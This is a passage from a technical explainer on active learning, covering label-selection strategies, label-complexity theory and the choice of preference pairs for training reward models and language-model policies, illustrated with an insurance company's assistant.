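p·E(m₁) + (1 − p)·E(αm₂),

where E is a falling curve and a small α means that labels in the hard region take effect slowly. Take p = 0.8, α = 0.1 and E(m) = e^(−m). At the start, extra labelling in the easy region reduces the error at a rate of 0.8, and in the hard region at a rate of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so easy examples are worth forty times as much. After m random labels the two rates are 0.8e^(−0.8m) and 0.02e^(−0.02m). They are equal at m = ln 40 / 0.78, or about 4.7, and from then on the hard region is the better place for a label. Real errors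 fall far more slowly than this curve, so the switch comes later.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. A network that also learned from the unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy when TypiClust chose the ten images to label, a 39.4% improvement over choosing them at random. TypiClust also helped networks trained only on the labelled images, whereas uncertainty sampling did no better than random selection at 10 or 50 labels a round.

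Hard examples seem to be poor choices for the first labels, even when uncertainty is estimated well. Hacohen and colleagues tested whether uncertainty sampling does badly early on because a barely trained network estimates its uncertainty badly. They trained a second network on the whole labelled data set and used its much more reliable uncertainty to choose the examples. The results were even worse than with ordinary uncertainty sampling.

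No fixed number of labels separates a small budget from a large one. In the baseball and hockey experiment that Settles described, uncertainty sampling with a simple classifier already helped after 30 labels. Hacohen and Weinshall (2023), in *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited*, proposed a test for whether a project's budget is small or large, but it requires training many models. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, got inconsistent answers when they tried to reproduce the test.

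They proposed a single objective for all budgets instead. It weights coverage by uncertainty:

UC(S) = E_x [ U(x) · max_{s∈S} k(x, s) ],

where U(x) is the classifier's uncertainty about x and k(x, s) = exp(−d(x, s)²/σ²) measures how similar x is to a labelled example s. Two adjustments move the method from one strategy to the other. Before each round, it rescales the classifier's probabilities so that they match its accuracy on some labelled examples held out from training. A classifier with few labels is usually poor, so rescaling makes it almost equally unsure about everything, and only coverage affects the choice. The method also sets σ to the smallest distance between any two labelled examples. As labels accumulate σ shrinks, until each example covers little more than itself and the method becomes uncertainty sampling.

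The results for CIFAR-10 show the reversal, as average accuracy gains over random selection in percentage points:

| Method | Small budgets | Middle budgets | Large budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (uncertainty) | −0.4 | −0.1 | 2.5 |
| Core-set | −2.7 | −13 | −10 |
| BADGE | −0.5 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| TypiClust | 3.7 | 4.9 | −0.8 |
| Uncertainty Herding | 5.5 | 7.8 | 3.0 |

Uncertainty Herding also had the highest average gain at every budget level on the other four image collections in the comparison. Core-set's losses contradict the theory of Yehuda and colleagues, which recommends Core-set for large budgets. Bae and colleagues set the boundaries between the three budget ranges by hand and tested only images, so their results are weaker evidence for a company with a pool of text.

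### The first labels, and the embeddings behind them

At the start there is no trained classifier to score the pool, a problem known as the cold start. The usual solution is to label a random sample first. TypiClust and ProbCover need no labels, so they can choose the first batch, but they depend on embeddings that place similar examples close together.

*No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (Rauch, Wirth and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of embeddings matters for text. The researchers trained a simple classifier for each of ten tasks on embeddings from each of seven language models, including the older BERT and five leaders of a public ranking of embeddings. For starting sets of up to about 300 labels, TypiClust performed best most often, and core-set did consistently worse than random selection. TypiClust's advantage was large on Banking77, where the classifier sorts bank customers'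 questions into 77 categories, especially with the better embeddings. It was marginal on QNLI, a yes-or-no task about whether a sentence answers a question. Even where TypiClust started ahead, classifiers that began with randomly selected examples usually caught up within five to ten rounds.

Rauch and colleagues attribute the small gain on QNLI to the task's simplicity. The gain may also be small because embeddings mostly group sentences by subject, and a sentence on the right subject may not answer the question. The insurance company's task is similar, because "your policy covers this" and "your policy does not cover this" have nearly the same embedding. TypiClust will probably help the company less than it would help a bank that sorts questions by topic.

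The best strategy for later rounds also varied. Margin sampling was best in 76% to 94% of comparisons on three easier tasks, including sorting news by topic, but rarely on harder ones, where entropy and BADGE did best. BADGE was best more often with good embeddings than with BERT's. A model's place in the ranking did not reliably predict which strategy would work best for it.

### Rare classes

Suppose one in 1,000 of the assistant's answers wrongly tells a customer that a policy has lapsed. A random sample of 500 answers would contain 0.5 such cases on average, and the chance of it containing none is about 61% (0.999⁵⁰⁰). To expect 50 cases, the company would have to label 50,000 answers. At four minutes each, that would take more than 3,300 hours, over eight times its budget.

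Moderate imbalance is less of a problem, because uncertainty-based methods tend to correct it. In *Deep Active Learning for Lung Disease Severity Classification from Chest X-rays* (2025), normal X-rays made up 13.7% of a random selection but 30.5% of the images chosen by one such method. Under extreme imbalance, uncertainty sampling can instead pick mostly from the dominant class, according to *GALAXY* (2022). *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (2020) warns that the budget may run out before the learner finds a single rare example.

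When OpenAI built a filter for harmful content, some of the categories it needed to detect were rare. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, report that only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. For some categories, they had a language model, GPT-3, write the first examples. They then selected real texts in three ways: at random, from those the classifier scored as probably harmful, and from those it was unsure about. In an experiment with about 2,000 labels a round, hateful threats made up 0.67% of the texts chosen this way and 0.03% of random ones, or roughly 13 texts a round instead of fewer than one. The experiment did not test the three methods separately, so the gain may come more from selecting probable positives than from selecting uncertain texts.

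Projects without a usable first classifier often find their first positives by searching for keywords or for texts similar to a few known cases, as *SIMILAR* (2021) does with images. Such searches find only the kinds of positive that people already have in mind. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) tested whether active learning then finds the other kinds. The target was hate speech against any religious group, which made up 1.34% of a collection of social media comments, but all 50 positives in the starting set were about Muslims. After 1,000 more labels, a classifier trained on examples chosen by uncertainty sampling recognised 2% of the hate speech against other groups, while one trained on randomly chosen examples recognised 17%. The first classifier had marked such comments as harmless with high confidence, so uncertainty sampling rarely chose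 them.

Discriminative active learning reached 55%. It trains a second classifier to tell labelled examples from unlabelled ones, then selects the unlabelled examples that look least like the labelled ones. Silcock and Löwe can't explain why core-set, which also seeks out unfamiliar examples, reached only 16%. Every classifier in the hate speech test still performed poorly, and more than four in five of the comments each one flagged were false alarms. On an easier task with news articles, all eight active learning methods found at least 86% of the missing group.

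The insurance company would run the same risk if it started from answers that customers had complained about. It could not search for kinds of misleading answer that nobody had noticed, and it might not be able to tell from an overall accuracy score that they were missing.

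## What theory says about how many labels selection can save

Experimental results vary between datasets, so the insurance company cannot use them to predict how many labels selection will save it. Theorists instead prove how many labels a learner must request, on every problem that meets stated assumptions, to have a high probability of finding a classifier whose error is within ε of the best available. This number is the learner's label complexity. Theorists compare it with that of passive learning, in which people label examples drawn at random. The formulas below leave out constant factors, so they show how the number of labels grows but not exactly how many to buy.

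### Finding a cutoff

Suppose an update to the company's assistant introduced a fault at an unknown time, so that every answer before the update is sound and every answer after it is misleading. The company has its answers in order of time, so it only has to find when the update happened. Each available classifier is a cutoff that marks all answers after a certain time as misleading.

If reviewers check 1,000 random answers, the last sound one and the first misleading one will each lie, on average, about 0.1% of the pool away from the change. In general, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε random labels. Binary search needs far fewer labels and starts with the middle answer. If that answer is sound, the change comes later, so reviewers next check the answer three quarters of the way through; if it is misleading, they check the one a quarter of the way through. Each label halves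 the range that could contain the change, so after ten labels only 1/1,024 of the pool remains in doubt.

Binary search therefore takes about log₂(1/ε) labels. Halving the error takes one more label with binary search, but twice as many labels with passive learning. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives an example that takes a million random labels but only about 20 selected ones. Theorists call this an exponential saving, and much of their work is about how far it extends beyond cutoffs.

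### When each label rules out very little

Now suppose the fault was temporary, with an unknown beginning and end. Dasgupta showed in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) that this small change can eliminate the saving. Suppose the fault affected 0.2% of the answers, filling exactly one of 500 equal stretches of the timeline, and the company wants an error below 0.1%. A sound answer rules out only the stretch it came from, so reviewers must check about 250 stretches to have an even chance of finding the fault, whatever order they choose. The number of labels is again on the order of 1/ε.

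If there had been no fault, the company might well have guessed at the start that every answer was sound. It would have been right, but it would have needed just as many labels to confirm the guess.

A longer fault is much easier to find. If it affected 10% of the answers, reviewers would need about ten random labels to find one misleading answer. Two binary searches of about ten labels each would then find where the fault begins and ends. So the same set of classifiers can require about 30 labels or several hundred, depending on the fault's length, which the company doesn't know when it sets its budget.

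Dasgupta measures this difficulty with the splitting index, ρ. The learner has to eliminate at least one classifier from every pair that disagrees on more than a fraction ε of the examples, and ρ is the share of these pairs from which a well-chosen label will eliminate a classifier, whichever way the label turns out. Learning takes at least about 1/ρ labels, and about d/ρ are enough, apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. It is the largest number of examples that the classifiers can label in every possible combination, which is 1 for cutoffs and 2 for temporary faults. For cutoffs ρ is one half, but for very short faults it falls to about ε.

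### Labelling only where classifiers disagree

Most pools have no natural order to search. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner devised a method, now nicknamed CAL, that works with any set of classifiers as long as one of them makes no mistakes. CAL keeps track of the version space, which contains every classifier that agrees with all the labels so far. It takes unlabelled examples in random order and treats each one as follows:

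1. It checks whether any two classifiers in the version space disagree about the example.
2. If they disagree, it requests a label and discards every classifier that predicted the wrong one.
3. If they all agree, it accepts their prediction without requesting a label.

In the cutoff problem, the classifiers disagree only about answers between the last one known to be sound and the first one known to be misleading. If the change came halfway through 1,000 answers and CAL takes them in random order, it requests about 14 labels and infers the other 986. This is close to the ten that binary search needs, even though CAL does not look for the most informative answer. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) presents a method that does, which comes within a logarithmic factor of the fewest possible labels, and proves that improving on this factor is NP-hard.

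Neither CAL nor binary search can recover from a wrong label. Suppose the answers change from sound to misleading 70% of the way through, but the middle answer is misleading for an unrelated reason. Binary search then moves to the first half, finds only sound answers there, and places the cutoff at 50%, which misclassifies a fifth of the pool.

Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, presented A², the first active learning algorithm that works with any kind of noise. It discards a classifier only when a whole sample of labels counts against it:

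1. It draws random examples from the region where the remaining classifiers disagree, and requests their labels.
2. It calculates a lower and an upper bound on each classifier's error in that region.
3. It discards every classifier whose lower bound is above the smallest upper bound. For example, if one classifier's error is between 5% and 9%, A² discards another whose error is between 12% and 18%.
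4. It repeats these steps until the region has shrunk by half, then starts a new round inside the smaller region.

After ten rounds, the region contains less than 0.1% of all examples. Balcan and colleagues also proved that A² never needs many more labels than passive learning.

Both algorithms save labels only if the region of disagreement shrinks quickly as the learner discards bad classifiers. In 2007, Steve Hanneke introduced a measure of this, the disagreement coefficient. Let h* be the best classifier, and let B(h*, r) contain every classifier that differs from h* on at most a share r of the examples. DIS(B(h*, r)) is the set of examples about which at least two of those classifiers disagree. The coefficient is

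θ = sup_{r>0} P[DIS(B(h*, r))] / r,

the largest value, over all r, of the region's share of the examples divided by r. A small θ means that classifiers close to the best one disagree with each other only in a small part of the pool.

With cutoffs, the classifiers that differ from the best one on at most 1% of answers are those that put the change up to 1% earlier or later, so the region of disagreement covers 2% of the pool and θ is 2. θ is much larger for a fault that affects 0.2% of answers. When r is just above 0.2%, B(h*, r) includes classifiers that miss the real fault and mark a tiny stretch somewhere else as misleading. That stretch could be anywhere, so the region covers the whole pool and θ is at least 500. Once the learner has found the fault and r is smaller, the region covers at most 4r and the search speeds up.

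If some classifier is perfect, CAL needs on the order of θ × d × log(1/ε) labels, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, while passive learning needs d/ε. CAL therefore keeps the exponential saving whenever θ is modest.

### How noise removes the exponential saving

The company is unlikely to have a perfect classifier, because its reviewers make mistakes and even correct labels may not follow a pattern its classifiers can express. Let ν be the error of the best available classifier. In 2006 Kääriäinen proved that, for any set of classifiers, there are problems on which every active learner needs on the order of ν²/ε² labels. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) raised this lower bound to dν²/ε². The corresponding bound for passive learning is dν/ε².

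For ε = 0.1%, the formulas give these numbers of labels, before multiplying by d:

| Error of the best classifier (ν) | Active learning | Passive learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 50,000 | 20 |
| 20% | 40,000 | 200,000 | 5 |

Selection can still reduce the number of labels by a factor of 1/ν, but this factor no longer grows as the company demands more accuracy. With ν at 5%, cutting ε from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of labels needed from 25 to 2,500. Without noise, binary search would need only three more labels for the same improvement.

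A linear classifier that uses 99 features of each answer has a VC dimension of 100. If ν is 5%, getting within 1% of the best such classifier could take on the order of 2,500 selected labels or 50,000 random ones, and the company can afford only the 2,500. Getting within 0.1% could take 250,000 selected labels, more than there are answers in the pool.

The proof relies on examples whose labels are nearly random. Suppose reviewers easily recognise about 90% of answers as sound, but the other 10% are so ambiguous that reviewers give the more common verdict only 52% of the time. Finding out which verdict is more common takes thousands of labels, just as predicting a very close election takes a large poll. An active learner can skip the easy 90%, so it needs fewer labels than a passive one, but it still needs thousands for the ambiguous 10%.

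The location of the noise also matters. According to Dasgupta, errors scattered evenly over the pool do relatively little harm. Errors near the boundary between the classes do more, because the region of disagreement becomes noisier as it shrinks. Balcan and colleagues observe that the most informative examples are typically also the most prone to noise. The company's reviewers will probably make most of their mistakes on borderline answers, where errors are more harmful.

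Dasgupta simulated a learner of this type on two overlapping classes in ten dimensions, where the best linear classifier had an error of 5%. The learner requested fewer than 70 labels from a stream of 500 examples. After 50 labels, its error was as low as a passive learner's after about 500. However, selection gave no advantage until the error had fallen to about 8%. This fits the image experiments in which uncertainty sampling failed with small budgets and helped with large ones. The simulation is also optimistic, because the learner used the tightest possible error bound, which a real project could not calculate.

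For almost two decades, it was unclear whether selection always helps when there is noise. The general guarantees for noisy data multiplied the ν²/ε² term by θ or a similar quantity, so they showed no improvement over passive learning when θ was large. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) settled the question with an algorithm whose guarantee does not include that factor in its leading term. For every set of classifiers, this term is smaller than passive learning's by a factor proportional to ν. The short temporary fault remains a hard case because, without noise, the leading term is zero and the remaining terms determine how many labels the learner needs.

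### Blind spots that more labels don't correct

CAL and A² keep every classifier that could still be the best. Uncertainty sampling usually keeps only one, and labels the examples nearest its boundary. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, describe a simple case in which this leads to a permanent mistake. Applied to the insurance company, it has answers in four groups along a line, and a classifier that must choose a cutoff and mark everything to its right as misleading. From left to right, the groups are:

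- 45% of the pool, all sound;
- 5%, all misleading;
- 5%, with the left half sound and the right half misleading;
- 45%, all misleading.

The best cutoff is immediately after the first group. It misclassifies only the sound half of the third group, or 2.5% of the pool. But if the company starts with five random labels, there is a 59% chance that they all come from the two large groups. The learner then puts its cutoff about midway between those two groups, inside the third group. The answers closest to the cutoff are all in the third group, so the learner requests labels only there and settles on a cutoff at that group's centre. This cutoff misclassifies the whole second group, or 5% of the pool. Buying more labels doesn't reduce the error, because the learner classifies the second group as sound with high confidence and never requests a label from it.

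This is sampling bias, in which the labelled examples no longer resemble the pool and the learner cannot detect the mismatch. A larger initial random sample would include examples from a group that makes up 5% of the pool, but it would probably miss a group as rare as the answers in which customers were wrongly told that a policy had lapsed.

CAL and A² avoid the trap because every cutoff between the two large groups remains a candidate at first, so the second group stays in the region of disagreement. Beygelzimer and colleagues instead give examples a chance of selection and weight each label by one over that chance. Dasgupta and Hsu sort the pool into a hierarchy of clusters and request labels for random members of each. They split clusters with mixed labels and request fewer labels from those that appear pure. If m nearly pure clusters in the hierarchy together cover the pool, the number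 of labels needed is roughly proportional to m.

### Why the theorems don't predict savings for large networks

A large neural network can fit almost any set of labels. For nearly every unlabelled example, some setting of its weights fits all the labels so far and predicts "sound", while another fits them and predicts "misleading". The region of disagreement then covers almost the whole pool, and CAL would request a label for almost every answer. A² has the same problem because its error bounds are extremely loose for such flexible models. It would also have to compare an unmanageable number of classifiers. Beygelzimer and colleagues gave loose bounds and intractable computation as two reasons why algorithms like A² had not yet been used in practice.

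Many of the theorems also assume a training procedure that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on the labelled data. Finding that classifier is intractable even for linear classifiers in many dimensions, and training a neural network doesn't guarantee finding it. The theorems also don't account for pretraining. A pretrained network already represents much of what distinguishes one answer from another, so it may need far fewer labels than a bound based on d suggests, whether the company selects them or draws them at random. The theorems also assume that future examples will resemble the pool, which may stop being true whenever the company updates its assistant.

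*Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) narrows the gap by giving the first nearly optimal guarantees for active learning with neural networks. The proofs balance how closely a network can match the best classifier against how accurately its weights can be estimated from the labels. A company that adapts a pretrained model has much less control over that balance.

Zhu also shows that the exponential saving returns, even with heavy noise, if the classifier may abstain. A wrong prediction has a loss of 1, so guessing between two equally likely labels has an average loss of one half, and abstaining is assigned a slightly smaller loss. The learner then doesn't need thousands of labels to settle a 52–48 split. The insurance company would send such answers to a reviewer instead of training the classifier to decide them, which would move some of the cost from labelling to review.

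Measured savings are much smaller than exponential. Beygelzimer and colleagues tested one version of their weighted method on five standard datasets. It requested between 40% and 82% of the labels and had error rates close to or below those of passive learning. Their other version needed less than a third of the labels to distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) found that selection improved results by only 1–4% over random sampling when labels were scarce. Training on altered copies of the labelled examples, or on the unlabelled examples as well, improved results by up to 60%. Selection still improved results further when combined with these methods, so Werner and colleagues recommend adding it last.

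## Choosing which pairs of answers people compare

The insurance company's classifier can flag misleading answers, but the company also wants its assistant to write fewer of them, and it can train the assistant on preference comparisons to do this. Setting up a comparison takes more decisions than picking a stored answer to label, because the company has to choose a question (the prompt) and then two answers to it. If the assistant drafts 16 answers to each of 200,000 questions, there are 120 possible pairs per question and 24 million in total.

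The company also has to decide which version of the assistant writes the answers. Early versions may get the flood clause wrong. After some training, the answers may all get it right but differ in how clearly they explain it, and comparisons of early answers reveal little about clarity. In offline training, all the answers come from the starting version. In online training, people compare answers from the current version while training continues, so the reward model keeps training on the kind of answer it has to score.

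### Queries where predictions disagree

Researchers have selected pairs in this way since they first used human comparisons to train large neural networks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched two clips of a program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually within 3 to 5 seconds. A reward model learned from these choices while the program trained to maximise the reward the model predicted. Each experiment with human feedback took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of the contractors' time.

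The reward model was an ensemble of predictors, each fitted to a different random resample of the comparisons. To choose queries, Christiano and colleagues generated many pairs of clips, used each predictor to predict which clip the contractor would prefer, and sent contractors the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Collecting comparisons online improved the results, but selecting them this way had mixed effects and made performance worse on some tasks. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and suggested that selecting queries by their expected value of information would be ideal. A later dissertation, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, tested several explanations for the mixed results and found that the advantage of selected queries over random ones depended strongly on the environment and the task.

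The first attempt with language models was *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), in which Gleave and Irving fine-tuned an ensemble on human comparisons, giving each member a different random final layer. Choosing pairs by how much the members disagreed worked no better than choosing them at random. On artificial data, the ensemble's predictions were only slightly more accurate where the members agreed than where they disagreed, so disagreement was a poor guide to its errors.

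### How much one comparison reveals

Statisticians have studied which comparisons are most informative when the estimates of uncertainty are sound. Suppose a reward model computes a list of features φ for each answer and multiplies them by weights θ to get the reward. For answers a and b to the same prompt, let z = φ(a) − φ(b). The difference in reward is then θ·z, and as Liu and colleagues point out, fitting the Bradley-Terry formula becomes a logistic regression on z. Fisher information measures how precisely data determine the weights, and one comparison adds

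p(1 − p) z zᵀ,

where p is the probability that the annotator prefers a.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the two rewards are equal, at 0.25, and falls to 0.20 when they differ by 1 and 0.045 when they differ by 3. To estimate the difference in reward between two particular answers with a standard error of 0.2, the company would need about 100 comparisons if the answers are nearly tied, but about 550 if the true difference is 3. With a difference of 3, annotators would choose the better answer almost every time, which shows that the difference is large but not how large.

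The factor z zᵀ matters just as much, because two answers can tie by being the same. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking whether a remark about water-rich vegetables is positive or negative. The answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." have almost the same features, so we learn almost nothing from a choice between them. We learn much more from a choice between "positive" and "Neutral". The most useful near-ties are between answers that differ in many ways but seem equally good.

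Optimal experimental design extends this to choosing a whole set of comparisons. D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the total Fisher information, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. G-optimal design minimises the largest variance in any pair's predicted reward difference. Both favour pairs that give information about poorly known weights, so the hundredth comparison of the same kind adds less than the first.

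With an ensemble, the learner can use the variance of the predicted choice instead. The variance is zero when the members agree, even if they all predict a tie. For small disagreements, it is approximately

Var(p) ≈ [p(1 − p)]² × Var(reward difference).

The same disagreement about rewards therefore counts about 30 times as much for a near-tie as for a pair whose rewards differ by 3. Like Fisher information, this rule directs more of the budget to near-ties.

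Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested favoring pairs with high p(1 − p) in simulated tournaments of 100 items with hidden values. Their method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and the Bradley-Terry formula fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to estimate the values more accurately than their method did. The tournament problem is easier than the insurance company's because a tournament compares the same items repeatedly, while a reward model must score answers that nobody has compared.

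Real annotators may also be less reliable on the pairs that score highest on these formulas. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) notes that people give ambiguous, low-confidence answers when two items are nearly identical or entirely dissimilar. If the company's reviewers chose at random half the time on near-ties, the factor of 0.25 would fall to 0.06. A pair that differs by 1, judged with full attention, would then be three times as informative as a near-tie.

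The best pairs also depend on what the company wants to learn. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) reports tests of two selection rules for ranking existing models rather than training one. One rule favoured prompts where the preferred answer was most uncertain, and the other favoured the least similar answers. Both did worse than uniform sampling.

### Stopping once the better answer is clear

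D-optimal and G-optimal design reduce uncertainty about rewards even where it no longer affects which answer wins. Suppose the model estimates one pair's reward difference as 2, give or take 1.5, and another's as 0.1, give or take 0.4. G-optimal design would put more effort into the first pair because its interval is wider, even though the whole interval is above zero and the better answer is already clear. The second pair is still undecided because its interval includes zero.

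Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, build on this observation. Their simpler algorithm selects the pair with the largest value of

width − |estimated difference|,

where the width is the "give or take" figure. The two pairs above score −0.5 and 0.3, so the undecided one comes first.

In one example comparing the two approaches, there are d pairs, each of which depends on its own weight. All the reward differences are 1 except one, which is a small number ε. A G-optimal rule spreads its labels almost evenly, so every pair receives as many as the hardest one needs, and the total is on the order of d/ε². The simpler algorithm stops labelling each easy pair once it is settled, so it needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

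Zhao and Jun's other algorithm has a more general guarantee. It aims to identify the better answer in every pair with high probability, and the leading term in the number of labels it needs is proportional to

ρ* = min_λ max_z zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / (θ·z)².

Here λ is the share of labels each pair receives, and H(λ) is the average Fisher information per label. The numerator measures how uncertain a pair's reward difference remains under that allocation, and the denominator is the square of the true difference. ρ* is therefore the difficulty of the hardest pair under the best allocation. It is small when the pool is easy, whereas earlier guarantees for this problem covered only the worst case.

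They also prove a lower bound for any method that reaches the same goal. If no true difference exceeds 3, ρ* is at most 2.8 times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound, so no method can improve the leading term by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features and that there are no exact ties. The algorithm also has to collect its chosen comparisons a second time, because the proof requires final labels that did not influence the choice of pairs.

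Zhao and Jun tested the simpler algorithm on stored human comparisons from Anthropic, using a small language model to compute the features and training only the weights. Over 50 runs, it predicted people's choices more accurately than random sampling and four other selection rules. D-optimal design did well at first but then stopped improving, while choosing the pairs closest to a tie started slowly and caught up later. On artificial data, choosing only the closest pairs did much worse than every other method. The 40 hardest pairs mostly involved one combination of features, so the learner used its comparisons on them and learned little about the other 60 pairs.

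Zhao and Jun's goal, however, counts all mistakes equally. When two answers' rewards differ by 0.1, annotators prefer the better one only about 52.5% of the time, and ranking the two the wrong way round does the company almost no harm. An algorithm that must rank every pair correctly uses most of its labels on these close pairs. Zhao and Jun leave open how improving the reward model affects a language model trained on it.

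### Different prompts in each batch

None of these criteria prevents a batch from filling up with similar prompts. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) tested BALD, the information-gain score that Gleave and Irving had used. Only about 70% of the prompts in each batch selected this way were distinct, and BALD did no better than random selection on comparisons of Reddit post summaries.

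Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for unfamiliar prompts to the BALD score U:

U(x, y₁, y₂) + β [log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)/d].

D(x) measures how far prompt x is from its neighbours in the whole collection, n(x) counts the neighbours that are already in the training set or the current batch, and d is the number of dimensions in the embedding. The function ψ grows roughly logarithmically, and β sets the size of the bonus. A prompt in a sparse region starts with a high bonus, which falls each time one of its neighbours joins the batch. These updates need no retraining, so they suit large batches.

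BAL-PM needed 33% fewer human comparisons than random selection to predict people's choices equally well on the Reddit summaries, and 68% fewer on news summaries that it had not trained on. The reduction on Reddit summaries stayed between 31% and 33% whether the features came from a language model with 7, 70 or 140 billion parameters. Melo and colleagues warn that the bonus could favour nonsensical prompts if their embeddings are widely scattered. They measured only how well the reward model predicted choices, not whether it helped to train a better language model.

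### Near-ties for the reward model, large gaps for the policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model, called the policy, on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable.

A policy trained in this way learns little from near-ties. If the rewards differ by 0.1, almost half of the labels push the policy towards the worse answer, and the rest push it towards an answer that is hardly better. If the rewards differ by 3, about 95 labels in 100 push it towards a much better answer. A reward model can make more use of near-ties because it combines many noisy choices into an estimate of what people value. It also needs to distinguish between close answers because, as the policy improves, more of its answers will be similar in quality.

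Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared rules of both kinds. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote an answer, and an ensemble estimated each answer's reward and its uncertainty. Suppose the estimates for three answers are 2 ± 0.5 for A, 0 ± 0.5 for B and 0.5 ± 2 for C. The rules pick different pairs:

- InfoMax picks the pair whose predicted choice is most uncertain. It takes B and C, because the chance that C wins could be anywhere from 12% to 95%.
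- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap that is still plausible. It takes A and C, because A's reward could be as high as 2.5 and C's as low as −1.5.

Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) also favors pairs with large gaps in reward. It draws two random sets of plausible rewards and picks the best answer under one set and the worst under the other. Ordinary double Thompson sampling picks the best answer under each, so it often compares two good answers.

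A large language model acted as the annotator, scoring each answer for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions. Melikidze and colleagues used the resulting pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter policy by DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives improvements over the starting model in percentage points. The policy's score is its average on four benchmarks, and the reward model's is from the RewardBench 2 test.

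| Selection rule | Answers to judge per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of less than 0.8 points for the policy and 2 points for the reward model as noise. By that standard, InfoMax was clearly worse than random selection for the policy and about equal to it for the reward model. This partly supports the division between near-ties and large gaps, but DeltaUCB was best for the reward model as well. One reason may be that the annotator's judgments of close pairs were noisy.

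Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better policy than training on 60,000 random pairs. The paper therefore claims equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the data. The reward model gained less from selection, needing about 40,000 pairs to match training on the complete dataset without selection. About 70% of the DeltaUCB policy's advantage over random pairs came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, and almost none came from mathematics or instruction-following.

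DeltaQwen raises doubts about buying these labels at all. It pairs an answer from a large model with one from a much smaller model in the same family and assumes that the large model's answer is better. It produced the best policy without any annotator judgments. When one answer is much better, an annotator's choice is easy to predict, so the company may not need to pay for it. But DeltaQwen's reward model was much worse than one trained on random pairs, and its policy's advantage shrank sharply under two alternatives to DPO. The method would also be risky where a larger model is not reliably better, as may be true of questions about one insurer's policies.

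### Online updating and pair selection

The largest reported saving comes from Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind. They trained a version of Gemma, an open language model with 9 billion parameters, on prompts covering topics from coding to reading comprehension. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in for the annotators. They compared four procedures:

1. Offline training collected all the comparisons from the starting model.
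2. Periodic training retrained the reward model and the policy after every 25,600 comparisons, and then collected new answers from the updated policy.
3. Online training updated both after every 64 comparisons. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the simulated annotator compared two of them chosen at random.
4. Information-directed exploration did the same, but selected the two answers for which the predicted choice varied most across an ensemble of 100 small networks.

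The ensemble differed from the one that Gleave and Irving tested. Its members all shared the features of a single language model, and each included a network with fixed random weights, a standard way to keep members from becoming too similar. The ensemble added less than 5% to the model's size.

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the results of offline training with 200,000. Part of this tenfold reduction came from online updating, since online training with random pairs was already much better than offline training. Selecting the pairs improved the results further. Asghari and colleagues call both gains enormous but give no separate figure for selection, so the tenfold reduction does not measure how much selecting pairs would help a company that already trains online.

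The online procedures also added a small positive constant to each training signal. Earlier online methods had improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply, and the constant prevented this, so some of the gain from online training depends on it.

Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion with offline training. They extrapolated this 1,000-fold saving by fitting a simple curve to each procedure's results and extending both curves. The offline curve had to be extended to 5,000 times the 200,000 comparisons available in the experiment. A small error in the slope of either curve would greatly change the predicted saving.

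### When random pairs did as well

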